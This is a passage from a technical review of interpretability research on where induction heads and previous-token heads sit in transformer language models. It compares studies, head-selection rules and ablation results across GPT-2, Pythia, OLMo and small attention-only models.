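| All three at once | As above | 35% |

The queries fit worst, although they seem the simplest part of the mechanism. Several heads in layer 0 attend to the current token or to other copies of it, which changes the vector at the current position in a regular way. The induction heads had evidently learned to use this changed vector, and did poorly when given the raw token embedding instead.

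The researchers then broadened the account by letting the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens, including the average effect of the other heads in layer 0, and treating heads that attend to copies of the current token as if they attended to the current token itself. This recovered 86%. Finally, they added a rough rule for exceptions to the previous-token head's usual behavior, which brought the total to 89%. In "I've", for example, the tokenizer split the apostrophe into two tokens, and the head at "ve" partly skipped them to attend to "I".

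The 35% and the earlier 65% are compatible because the two experiments changed different things in different models. A head can attend to nearly the right places while relying on inputs that the simple account leaves out. Both tests support the same order for the two layers, but the role of layer 0 changes because several of its heads help prepare the match. A deeper model could divide that preparation among several layers, which would be one reason its induction heads form above layer 1.

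### Many previous-token heads, many induction heads

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, traced which heads depend on which others in a two-layer attention-only model. The model had eight heads per layer and a width of 64, and it was trained on images instead of text. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to look back for the right one. The trained model reached 99.99% accuracy, compared with 50% for picking at random between the two labels shown.

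Three heads in layer 0 attended to the previous token. To find out what they contributed, Singh and colleagues removed groups of layer 0 heads while holding part of layer 1 as it had been before the removal:

| Heads removed from layer 0 | Accuracy with layer 1's attention held | Accuracy with layer 1's values held |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

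The previous-token heads mattered almost entirely for where layer 1 attended, and the other five heads for what it copied. Elhage and colleagues found no significant effect on what layer 1 copied in their own two-layer model, so the difference may come from the task or the training.

Next, Singh and colleagues held the values fixed, left only one head active in each layer, and tried the possible pairs. In the six pairs that stood out, one previous-token head could support three different induction heads, another could support two, and the third could support one. The strongest induction head worked with any of the three previous-token heads. The best pair alone reached 90% accuracy.

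Removing heads one at a time would have hidden most of this. Only one of the three previous-token heads had a strong effect when removed alone, and the other two could partly replace it. Similarly, in layer 1, removing the strongest induction head reduced accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head reached about 98% accuracy when it was the only one active in its layer, and so did the other seven together.

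This makes the distance between "the" previous-token head and "the" induction head hard to define in deeper models. If previous-token heads in layers 0 and 3 both feed induction heads in layers 4 and 5, the distances are 4, 5, 1 and 2 layers, and a study that reported only the strongest pair could give any of them. Two-layer models avoid this problem because the distance is always 1.

The model also formed more induction heads than it needed. When Singh and colleagues trained it with all but one layer 1 head switched off, it still learned the task whichever head they kept, but it took longer. Extra induction heads may form because spare heads are available and speed up learning. If language models behave the same way, wider models could have more induction heads even when the task doesn't require them.

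Removing the layer 0 heads' direct effect on the output, while keeping everything they supplied to layer 1, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. This is consistent with the idea that heads in the last layer deliver the answer while earlier heads prepare for them. The layer 0 heads did contribute directly earlier in training, but stopped as the induction heads formed.

### Four training runs of the same model

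In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed a two-layer, attention-only transformer as it trained on a large collection of text and code. The model had eight heads per layer and 3 million parameters. Previous-token heads began to form in the first layer before step 9,000, and induction heads began to form in the second layer during the next stage of training, which ended at step 17,500.

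The time needed to learn previous-token attention doesn't seem to explain the whole delay before induction heads form. When Singh and colleagues gave one head a perfect previous-token pattern from the start of training, their model still plateaued for a long time and then improved suddenly, much as it did without this change. The later steps, such as matching queries to keys and copying the label, also took time to learn.

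Wang and colleagues tracked the heads through a quantity called susceptibility. They sampled small changes to one head's weights and recorded the model's overall loss $L$ and its loss $\ell$ on one particular next token. Writing $\Delta L$ for the change in overall loss, the susceptibility is

$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta L,\; \ell - L)$$

This number is negative when changes that worsen the model's predictions overall tend to worsen its prediction of this token more than average, which suggests that the head helps predict the token. A positive number suggests that the head works against predicting it. With 16 heads, each token in its context has 16 such numbers, and tokens that depend on the heads in similar ways are close together on a map of these numbers.

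As the induction heads formed, tokens that completed a repeated pair separated from the others on the map. The method also revealed an unexpected group of spaces that follow other spaces, arranged by how many came before. The model apparently uses many heads to count these spaces, but Wang and colleagues don't yet know how. The model's tokenizer often leaves spaces as separate tokens, so other models may not need such a structure.

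Wang and colleagues also count a layer 0 head that attends to the current token as part of the induction circuit, because it stood out along with the previous-token and induction heads in all four of their training runs. This agrees with Redwood's finding that the queries depend on more than the raw embedding of the current token.

The four runs used the same architecture and training data but different starting weights and a different order of examples. An earlier study from the same group had identified the heads in each run:

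| Run | Previous-token heads (layer 0) | Current-token head (layer 0) | Induction heads (layer 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 |

The four runs could differ in how many previous-token and induction heads they formed, but not in which layers those heads formed. Two runs each produced two previous-token heads and two induction heads, and the other two produced one of each. In a survey with a single run per model size, like the small-model series of Olsson and colleagues, such a difference could look like an effect of size.

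## Surveys of induction heads across model sizes

In models of up to six layers, induction heads form in the last layer or just below it. But in the larger series that Olsson and colleagues trained, they form lower down, and in the 24- and 40-layer models most are in the first half of the layers. Other surveys cover more models but differ in which heads they count, and that choice alone can make induction heads seem to spread out as models grow.

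### From 4 to 40 layers

The larger series has six models. The parameter counts leave out embeddings, and the last column gives the share of each model's heads that a sample of 100 would cover:

| Layers | Parameters | Width | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Share in a sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 million | 512 | 8 | 32 | all |
| 6 | 42 million | 768 | 12 | 72 | all |
| 10 | 200 million | 1,280 | 20 | 200 | 50% |
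| 16 | 810 million | 2,048 | 32 | 512 | 20% |
| 24 | 2.7 billion | 3,072 | 48 | 1,152 | 9% |
| 40 | 13 billion | 5,120 | 40 | 1,600 | 6% |

The width is always 128 times the number of layers, so the series can't separate the effects of depth and width. The 40-layer model is ten times as deep and ten times as wide as the 4-layer model, with about 1,000 times as many parameters.

Most induction heads are in the lower half of the two larger models, which is layers 0 to 11 of the 24-layer model and layers 0 to 19 of the 40-layer model. This is lower than in the small six-layer model with MLPs, where they formed in the second-to-last layer, at a relative depth of 0.80.

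All three hypotheses still fit the result. Heads fixed at layer 4 would be in the lower half of both models, and so would heads at a constant relative depth of 0.4. Heads could also be spread over almost every layer, as long as slightly more than half were below the middle. Olsson and colleagues report only a majority, without giving a percentage or the score a head needed to be counted.

Chance is a less likely explanation, because if the two layers were chosen at random, the induction head would fall in the lower half only about 24% of the time in either model.

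In the plots behind this finding, Olsson and colleagues highlight a random sample of 100 heads, weighted toward those with high prefix-matching scores, and show the rest faintly. Because the sample is weighted by score rather than by layer, it shouldn't distort the depth at which induction heads appear. But it makes induction heads look more common than they are, especially in the 40-layer model, where the sample covers only 6% of the heads.

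A second complication is that some heads in the series have only local attention, so they can attend to earlier tokens only within a fixed distance. The prefix-matching test repeats a run of 25 random tokens, so the nearest correct target is 24 positions back. A local head with a shorter reach would score zero. If local heads were concentrated in certain layers, those layers would seem to have few induction heads for a reason unrelated to depth. Olsson and colleagues don't report the distance or which layers contain local heads.

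Induction scores separate induction heads from other heads less sharply in the larger series than in the small models. In a large model, moving the cutoff could therefore add or remove many borderline heads, and possibly change which layers contain most of the induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues describe three induction heads in the 40-layer model. One copies text literally and is in layer 21, at a relative depth of 0.54. Another helps with translation and is 14 layers earlier, in layer 7 (0.18). The third matches more abstract patterns, but the paper places it in layer 8 in a table and layer 26 in the text. The researchers chose these heads for their behavior, so we can't infer from them how common induction heads are at each depth.

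### GPT-2, GPT-Neo and about 40 heatmaps

Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, looked for induction heads in two families of public models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Lieberum reported potential induction heads "mostly starting in the mid-depth region" and named two clear examples:

| Model | Layers | Head | Relative depth |
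|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | layer 21, head 20 | 0.45 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | layer 12, head 0 | 0.39 |

The label "head 0" suggests that Lieberum counted from 0. Counting layers from 1 would lower the relative depths to 0.43 and 0.35.

Both heads are a little below the middle, like most induction heads in the 24- and 40-layer models. But if induction heads mostly start in the middle region, many others may be higher up, in which case GPT-2 and GPT-Neo would differ from the models Olsson and colleagues trained. Two examples aren't enough to tell. The heads are nine layers apart, but this is little evidence about fixed placement, because they come from different model families and Lieberum picked them for their clear attention patterns.

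Lieberum tested on a passage from *Harry Potter* followed by a repeat of the passage's first paragraph. In the repeat, nearly every token attended to the token that had followed its earlier copy. Ordinary prose is a less strict test than random tokens, because a head can sometimes find the right token through familiar word combinations.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the papers by Elhage and colleagues and Olsson and colleagues, scored every head in about 40 open models, again on random tokens. *Induction Mosaic* presents the results as one heatmap per model, with a column for each layer, a row for each head position and colors showing the induction scores. Some of the models are small ones that Nanda trained for interpretability research.

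The heatmaps include every head, so no selection rule affects them. They show scores as colors, so they are better for spotting high-scoring heads than for calculating their average layer. Anyone can recompute the scores with Nanda's TransformerLens library, originally called EasyTransformer.

### Twelve models and one test

Yin and Steinhardt used that library to compare 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven were Pythia models, four were GPT-2 models and one was Llama 2 7B. The shallowest had 6 layers and 48 heads, and the deepest had 48 layers and 1,200 heads.

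Yin and Steinhardt scored each head for induction on repeated random tokens and kept the top 2% in each model. Most heads do little or no induction, and the cutoff was meant to separate them from the few that do more. They took the 2% figure from earlier work on function-vector heads, so it isn't an estimate of how many induction heads a model has.

Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads were generally in the "early-middle layers" and that function-vector heads were slightly deeper. They selected 2% of heads for each type, so the difference in depth can't come from counting more heads of one type than the other.

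This is the first survey here that weighs against induction heads sitting at a fixed layer number. A head in layer 2 has a relative depth of 0.40 in a 6-layer model but only 0.04 in a 48-layer model, which is too early to count as early-middle. If the description holds for all 12 models, induction heads must sit at higher layer numbers in deeper models. It is less clear whether the layer number rises in exact proportion to model depth, because "early-middle" could cover relative depths from perhaps 0.2 to 0.5. Yin and Steinhardt plot each selected head and the average layer but don't list the layers.

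The measured positions of induction heads may also depend on when in training they are surveyed. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores at first and then lost them, but no induction head began as a function-vector head. Since function-vector heads are slightly deeper, a survey early in training might find induction heads a little deeper than one at the end.

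Results from other models are more mixed. *FlexModel* (2023), which presents software for studying models too large for one processor, found several induction heads in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, a 40-layer model. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) found high prefix-matching scores in a small group of heads from layer 31 upward in OPT-66B, a 64-layer model. These heads sit at a relative depth of at least 0.49, so induction heads don't appear before the halfway point in every deep model.

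*Universal Response* (2024) makes a small change to the residual stream at one token and follows how the effects build up through the model, without selecting any heads. In Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2 XL, signs of induction emerged gradually in the intermediate layers. The GPT-2 XL result is consistent with Lieberum's head in layer 21, but the method measures the combined effect of many components, so it can't locate heads precisely.

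### Separating size from depth

Pythia is useful because its models don't gain layers steadily as they gain parameters. Suppose, as an invented example, that the average induction head in the 410-million-parameter model were in layer 9. The two simplest hypotheses would then predict these average layers in the other models:

| Pythia model | Layers | Proportional placement | Fixed placement |
|---|---|---|---|
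| 70M | 6 | 2 | impossible |
| 160M | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| 410M | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| 1B | 16 | 6 | 9 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 12 | 9 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 12 | 9 |

The 1B model is the most informative because it has more than twice as many parameters as the 410M model but eight fewer layers. Its induction heads should be lower than the 410M model's if the number of layers determines their position, and higher if parameter count does. In most other families, including GPT-2, the larger model is also deeper, so both explanations predict higher induction heads in the larger model.

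Other pairs of models have the same depth and number of heads. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers and 384 heads, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers and 1,024 heads. The larger model in each pair is wider, so a consistent difference in the heads' positions would suggest that width or parameter count affects them. A difference in one pair wouldn't be enough, since two training runs of the same model can also differ.

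The 12 models include two pairs from different families that have the same number of layers, number of heads and head dimension. One pair is Pythia 410M and GPT-2 medium, and the other is Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B. Differences within these pairs would have to come from something else, such as the training data or how the model represents positions.

Yin and Steinhardt's written results are too general for most of these comparisons, but the 1B model offers a hint. In the invented example, fixed placement puts its average induction head at a relative depth of 0.60, past the middle, while proportional placement puts it at 0.39, which fits "early-middle" better.

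### How the top 2% rule creates apparent spread

The top 2% is about 1 head in the smallest of the 12 models and 24 in the largest. The larger group will tend to have a wider span (the distance from its lowest head to its highest) even if relative depths are distributed the same way in both models, as would happen with randomly placed heads.

To see how large the effect is, suppose that the relative depths of induction heads in every model follow a bell curve with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The expected span of $n$ independent heads is

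$$E[\text{span}] = c_n \times 0.12$$

where $c_n$ is a standard constant that depends only on the number of heads. It is 1.69 for 3 heads, 2.85 for 8 and 3.74 for 20. Applied to the models in the survey, with the top 2% rounded to whole heads, this gives:

| Models | Layers | Heads in total | Top 2% | Expected span, as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 48 | 1 | 0 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 128 | 3 | 0.20 |
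| Pythia 160M, GPT-2 small | 12 | 144 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Pythia 410M, Pythia 1.4B, GPT-2 medium | 24 | 384 | 8 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 720 | 14 | 0.41 |
| Pythia 2.8B, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B | 32 | 1,024 | 20 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,200 | 24 | 0.47 |

In this example, the span more than doubles from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL, even though the heads' relative depth stays the same. A plot of the selected heads would look like good evidence that the heads are spread out.

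Counting the layers that contain a selected head has the same weakness. If induction heads fell at random within a band covering about 40% of the layers, 3 heads in a 12-layer model would occupy an average of 2.4 of the band's 5 layers, or 20% of the model's layers. In a 32-layer model, 20 heads would occupy an average of 10.4 of the band's 13 layers, or 32% of the model's layers. The percentage rises because the sample has more heads, even though the band covers about the same share of both models.

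Selecting the top 2% of heads can also include weaker heads in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt found that the highest induction score rose slightly with model size, while the average score of the top 2% fell slightly. One explanation is that the number of strong induction heads grows more slowly than the total number of heads. For example, if a model had 1,024 heads, with 12 strong induction heads in layers 9 to 15, the top 2% would include eight weaker heads. If those eight were at random depths, they alone would span about 78% of the model's depth on average.

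*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a variant of the rule, selecting the top 2% of heads in each layer, with at least one per layer. This suits the study's aim of comparing scores between layers. But because every layer is guaranteed a selected head, the positions of those heads do not show how induction is spread across the model.

The expected spans also assume that the heads are independent, which isn't always true. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studied 3-billion-parameter models, including one that researchers grew from four layers by duplicating layers during training. The top 2% rule gave 12 induction heads in the grown model, repeated at intervals across its depth, and all 12 descended from four heads in the original. Their spread came from how the model was built, so they are closer to four separate pieces of evidence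 than to 12.

### Fixed thresholds, elbows and ablation counts

A fixed threshold counts every head that reaches a certain score. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, with some as high as 0.98. That is about 31 of the model's 1,024 heads, whereas the top 2% rule would select 20. The high-scoring heads are in various layers in both Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which has 48 layers and 2,304 heads.

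Thresholds exclude weak heads, which removes one cause of apparent spread. A larger model may still have a wider span because it has more heads above 0.3. The same threshold can also select different heads in different tests. A head that attends to several earlier copies at once may score high on a test that sums its attention to all of them and low on one that counts only a single copy.

An elbow rule looks for the point where scores stop falling steeply. It sorts the heads from highest to lowest score, draws a straight line between the first and last points, and cuts where the curve is farthest from the line. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, combined an elbow with two thresholds. If $K_{\text{elbow}}$ is the number of heads up to the elbow, and $K_{0.1}$ and $K_{0.3}$ are the numbers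 scoring above 0.1 and 0.3, they kept

$$K = \max\big(\min(K_{\text{elbow}},\, K_{0.1}),\; K_{0.3}\big)$$

The elbow determines how many heads the rule keeps, except that the rule always excludes heads scoring below 0.1 and includes those scoring above 0.3. For example, if the elbow came after 30 heads, but only 26 heads scored above 0.1 and 9 of those scored above 0.3, the rule would keep 26.

Under the elbow rule, GPT-2 small had 24 to 26 induction heads after fine-tuning (further training on specific tasks) on six datasets, and Llama-2-7B had 15 to 61. The top 2% rule would give 3 and 20. The larger model therefore has nearly seven times as many induction heads as the smaller one under the top 2% rule, but under the elbow rule it has anywhere from fewer to two and a half times as many.

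With the same bell curve as before, the elbow rule's counts would give an expected span of about 0.47 in GPT-2 small and between 0.42 and 0.56 in Llama-2-7B. The artificial increase mostly disappears because the two samples are closer in size. However, the number of heads in Llama-2-7B varied fourfold with the fine-tuning dataset, so a survey of only one version of the model could give a misleading count.

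Ablation offers a count based on what the heads do. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, the test was to predict a token that had followed an earlier copy of the current one, and the number of interest was how many heads had to be removed, one after another, to cause 80% damage:

| Model | Heads in total | Top 2% | Heads removed for 80% damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 8 | 22 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 20 | 28 |
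| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 16 | 6 |

By this measure, the top 2% includes too few heads in the Pythia models and mostly too many in the Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, the count rises with model size from 22 to 28, but the total number of heads nearly triples, so the share falls from 5.7% to 2.7%. A fixed percentage doesn't account for this change. Ablation counts are also imperfect, because a model with many spare heads needs more removals even if a few heads normally perform induction.

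### Measurements that would separate the hypotheses

No selection rule makes the distance between the lowest and highest induction heads a good measure of spread. A survey can use any reasonable rule if it compares summaries that don't grow with the number of heads. In a family whose induction heads average layer 5 in a 12-layer model, the hypotheses predict:

| Hypothesis | What to measure | Prediction for 48 layers |
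|---|---|---|
| Proportional placement | Average relative depth | Still 0.45, near layer 21 |
| Fixed placement | Average layer number | Still layer 5, a relative depth of 0.11 |
| Spread placement | Variance of relative depth | Higher than in the 12-layer model |

The median would work in place of the average and would be less sensitive to a single stray head. To allow for results between the first two hypotheses, a survey could fit

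$$\bar{l} = c\,(L-1)^b$$

where $\bar{l}$ is the average layer number of the induction heads, $L$ the number of layers, and $c$ a constant. Proportional placement predicts $b=1$, and fixed placement predicts $b=0$. With $b=0.5$, heads that averaged layer 5 of 12 would average about layer 10 of 48, so they would move up in layer number while their relative depth fell. Pythia's unusual layer counts would let researchers add parameter count to the fit and see which of the two matters.

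The sample variance is a suitable measure of spread because its expected value doesn't depend on how many heads the survey selects, as long as the heads are independent and the rule doesn't admit weaker heads in larger models. But it needs at least two heads, which rules out Pythia 70M under the top 2% rule, and it is very imprecise with three. If the depths follow a bell curve, the standard deviation estimated from three heads is typically off by nearly half of the true value, compared with about a sixth for 20 heads.

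A researcher could also compare equal numbers of heads by repeatedly drawing 3 of the 20 selected heads in Pythia 6.9B at random and averaging their spans. In the bell-curve example, the average would be 0.20 of the model's depth, the same as for the three heads in Pythia 160M. A clearly larger average would be evidence of spread. The draws have to be random because the three highest-scoring heads might cluster together even if the others don't.

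A survey could avoid selecting heads by weighting every head by its induction score, but it would first have to subtract the score expected by chance, because low scores add up in large models. On a sequence of 50 tokens repeated once, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014. A thousand such heads would contribute 14 to the total weight, more than the 12 from 20 strong heads that score 0.6 each. This would pull the average depth toward the middle of the model and increase the variance.

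## Previous-token heads and their induction partners, head by head

Surveys show roughly where induction heads sit, but rarely which previous-token heads work with them. Studies of individual heads give exact layers for both types, though for far fewer models. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, is the best documented. L4H11 means head 11 of layer 4. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so L4H11 in one model has no special relation to L4H11 in another.

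### Two lists for GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Working back from the output, they used path patching to trace the task to 26 heads. They ran the model on a sentence like this one, but gave a chosen later component the output that a single earlier head had produced on a sentence with three unrelated names. Every other component received that head's original output. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" shrinks, the later component depends on that head.

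Two of the heads, L5H5 and L6H9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John", as induction heads would. Wang and colleagues then found that two previous-token heads, L2H2 and L4H11, affect the answer through these heads' keys at "went". On repeated random tokens, L5H5 and L6H9 showed both prefix matching and copying, and L2H2 and L4H11 attended mainly to the previous token.

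In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) compared heads without starting from a task. They predicted each head's output from averages over 2 million tokens of web text, using how much attention the head usually gives from one kind of token to another and ignoring word order. Then they ranked all 144 heads by how far their average output differed from the prediction.

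Induction heads ranked high (L5H5 was 9th, L6H9 15th and L7H10 17th) because where they attend depends on what appeared earlier in the particular text. Previous-token heads ranked near the bottom. The prediction for such a head is poor in any one text, but the errors cancel over many texts because attention to the previous token averages out to statistics about which tokens usually precede which. Adler and colleagues name four of these heads. They also describe L5H1 as a known induction head. When a passage repeated, its output departed from the prediction more than any other head's.

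| Method | Previous-token heads | Relative depths | Induction heads | Relative depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching on one task | L2H2, L4H11 | 0.18, 0.36 | L5H5, L6H9 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| Ranking on web text | L0H7, L1H0, L2H3, L2H5 | 0.00, 0.09, 0.18, 0.18 | L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H10 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.64 |

The second list of induction heads contains the first, but the two lists of previous-token heads for the same model don't overlap. The previous-token heads have an average relative depth of 0.27 in one list and 0.11 in the other.

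Path patching finds the heads that matter for one kind of sentence. L7H10 has an induction score of 0.90, almost as high as L5H5's 0.93, but it isn't part of the "Mary" circuit. This may be because the heads that read the induction heads' output in this task are in layers 7 and 8, and an induction head in layer 7 could reach only those in layer 8. The ranking scores each head separately, so it can't test the claim by Adler and colleagues that L1H0, L2H3 and L2H5 feed the induction heads.

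Being a previous-token head is also a matter of degree. In 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the previous position gets more attention on average than the current position or any other distance back. L4H11 stands out because the distance with the second-most attention gets only 1% as much as the previous position. That ratio is 33% for L2H2 and 47% for L1H0. The other three heads on the second list rank outside the top eleven by this ratio.

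### How L4H11 finds the previous token

GPT-2 adds a learned code for each position to the token's embedding before layer 0. Replacing these codes with averages over blocks of ten positions, so that all ten tokens in a block share one code, leaves L4H11's attention almost unchanged. So L4H11 at position 500 doesn't find the previous token by looking for the code of position 499.

The head must therefore learn the order of nearby tokens from something else, most likely the rule that a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If an early head spreads its attention evenly over all the positions available to it, it averages three tokens at position 3 and four at position 4, so its output changes a little from each position to the next. Later heads can use this change as a position signal.

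Six heads in layers 1 to 3 (L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7) use the signal to find the previous token approximately. Near the current position, their attention scores rise toward later tokens. The current token is the last one they can attend to, so it would score highest, but these heads also lower the score of any token that matches the current one. This leaves the previous token with the highest score.

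In a hypothetical four-token text, the scores at the last token might be 2, 3, 4 and 5. Lowering the last score by 4 gives 2, 3, 4 and 1. Softmax then gives 64% of the attention to the third token, 24% to the second and the rest to the other two. The head attends mostly to the previous token but also to its neighbors. It works less well when the same token appears twice in a row, because the penalty for matching then lowers the previous token's score too.

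L4H11's scores have a sharp peak at the previous token instead of a dip at the current one. A head can easily favor tokens that resemble the current one, but resemblance doesn't identify the previous token, so L4H11 has to use information that earlier heads wrote. One plausible explanation is that the rough previous-token heads copy information about the previous token to the current position, and L4H11 then attends to the token that matches it.

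Two interventions suggest that earlier heads contribute to L4H11's attention pattern. Preventing every fifth position from attending to the position before it in layers 0 to 3 disrupts L4H11's attention, even though the original position codes are intact. Averaging the newer position signal over blocks of ten just before a head's own layer badly disrupts L2H2 but barely affects L4H11.

L4H11 also helps the model copy. When GPT-2 small is prompted to repeat "ninja turtle pirate" and has just written "ninja", it gives "turtle" a 99% chance of coming next. Changing L4H11's attention so that it marks "pirate" as the word after "ninja", and doubling the head's output, raises "pirate" to 65% and lowers "turtle" to 26%. Without the doubling, the prediction hardly changes, perhaps because other previous-token heads still mark "turtle" as the word after "ninja".

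GPT-2 small therefore seems to reach nearly exact previous-token attention in stages. A head in layer 0 could attend to the previous token using the original codes, but a head in layer 4 can also combine the outputs of several less precise heads. This gives a reason for a precise previous-token head to sit above layer 0. It doesn't predict where the head would sit in a deeper model, because the stages must occur in order, across at least a few layers, but could be many layers apart.

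The stages may matter less in other architectures. Pythia and OLMo apply position codes to each head's queries and keys, so even a head in layer 0 can compare relative positions directly.

### Induction heads that need a longer match

L5H1 and L5H5 are in the same layer but respond to different kinds of repetition. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) found this by splitting the layer's output into simpler components, each active on only a few kinds of text. Components from L5H1 responded mainly when at least two tokens in a row had appeared before.

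In a direct test on random tokens, L5H1's induction score was below 0.3 when only one token matched and above 0.7 when two or more matched. L5H5 scored about 0.7 even with a single match.

In another test, Kissane and colleagues took real text in which at least two tokens matched and replaced one of the repeated tokens so that only the last still matched. L5H1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5 still averaged 0.43. Both heads are in layer 5, so a head that needs longer matches doesn't have to be in a higher layer, at least in this model.

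The difference may also explain why L5H1 is missing from the first list. In the sentence about Mary and John, the first "John" follows "and" while the second follows a comma, so only one token matches and L5H1 would probably not respond.

The same problem can affect a survey, which could miss L5H1 if only one token repeats. When a whole run of random tokens repeats, almost every token has a long match behind it, so both heads score well.

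### Measuring heads in six models

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, applied one procedure to six models trained on natural text: three Pythia models, OLMo 1B, OLMoE, and a 124-million-parameter model with the same shape as GPT-2 small that was trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. OLMoE has 64 alternative MLPs in each layer and uses eight for each token, so only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active for any one token.

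The main test used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contained a random pair A B among filler tokens and ended with a second A, so the right prediction was B. L5H1 in GPT-2 small mostly doesn't respond to repetition like this, where only one token matches, so Xu's lists may leave out induction heads that need longer matches.

Xu first ranked heads by how much their output varied from one sequence to another. For each head, the outputs form a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how much the outputs vary in different directions. The participation ratio is

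$$PR = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

This measure equals 1 if all of a head's outputs lie along one direction, and rises as they spread over more. Heads are ranked by the sum of the excess over 1 across training, which favors heads whose output stayed varied for a long time. The ranking picks out heads that respond to the content of the text, but it doesn't show what they do. In Pythia 410M, only 3 of the 11 strongest induction heads were in the top 30.

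The lists of induction and previous-token heads come from a second measure, selectivity. It compares a head's attention to a target position with an even share:

$$s = \frac{\text{attention to the target}}{1/(T-k)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is the number of target positions. The target is B for induction and the position just before the final A for previous-token attention.

This formula can't be quite what Xu computed. With 256 tokens and one target, $s$ could never exceed 255, but the reported values run to 98 million. They make sense if the denominator is instead the average attention that the head actually gives to each of the other positions. Writing $a$ for the share of attention on the target, this gives

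$$s = \frac{a}{(1-a)/255}, \qquad a = \frac{s}{s+255}$$

| Selectivity | Approximate share of attention on the target |
|---|---|
| 30 | 11% |
| 50 | 16% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 681 | 73% |
| 27,776 | 99.1% |
| 81,792 | 99.7% |
| 98 million | over 99.999% |

Xu counted a head as an induction head if its selectivity was at least 50. A previous-token head needed a selectivity of at least 100, and previous-token attention had to be the strongest of six patterns, which included attention to the first token and to the current one. Under the corrected formula, these thresholds correspond to 16% and 28% of a head's attention. They are fairly lenient compared with Fittschen and colleagues' cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5, although the tests differ.

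Xu didn't require induction to be a head's strongest pattern, because many heads in the larger models attend mostly to the first token. In the three 1-billion-class models, 54% to 78% of heads do so. L11H14 in Pythia 410M also attends mostly to the first token, but it has an induction selectivity of 124, and removing it halved the model's accuracy on the test.

### What happened when Xu removed the heads

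To check that the selected heads mattered, Xu set their output to zero and measured how often the model still predicted B. As a control, Xu removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

In the 124-million-parameter model, removing the six heads ranked highest by participation ratio lowered accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing random heads lowered it to 10.6%. Three of the six were induction heads, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, compared with at most 1 point for any one of the other three, which were previous-token heads. The smaller drop for previous-token heads would be expected if several of them can substitute for each other, as Singh and colleagues found in their two-layer model.

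Removing just L5H0 and L8H2 from Pythia 160M lowered accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05%. In Pythia 410M, accuracy fell from 3.7% to 0.1% without the eight heads whose selectivity was at least 100, and to zero without the 11 at 50 or more. Xu took the threshold of 50 from this result and applied it to the larger models:

| Model | Intact | Without induction heads | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
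|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% (3 heads) | 0.00% (8 heads) | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% (3 heads) | 0.00% (9 heads) | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 0.00% (4 heads) | 0.30% (8 heads) | 1.30% |

Both kinds of head appear necessary, but the evidence is stronger for the induction heads. Xu gives identical control figures for the two removals, even though the previous-token heads are more numerous and mostly in other layers, so the controls probably match only the induction heads. Removing any eight of Pythia 1B's 128 heads could do some general damage, and these results don't show how much.

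The OLMoE result is also less specific, because removing random heads eliminated nearly three-quarters of the correct answers. But on ordinary web text, removing OLMoE's four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

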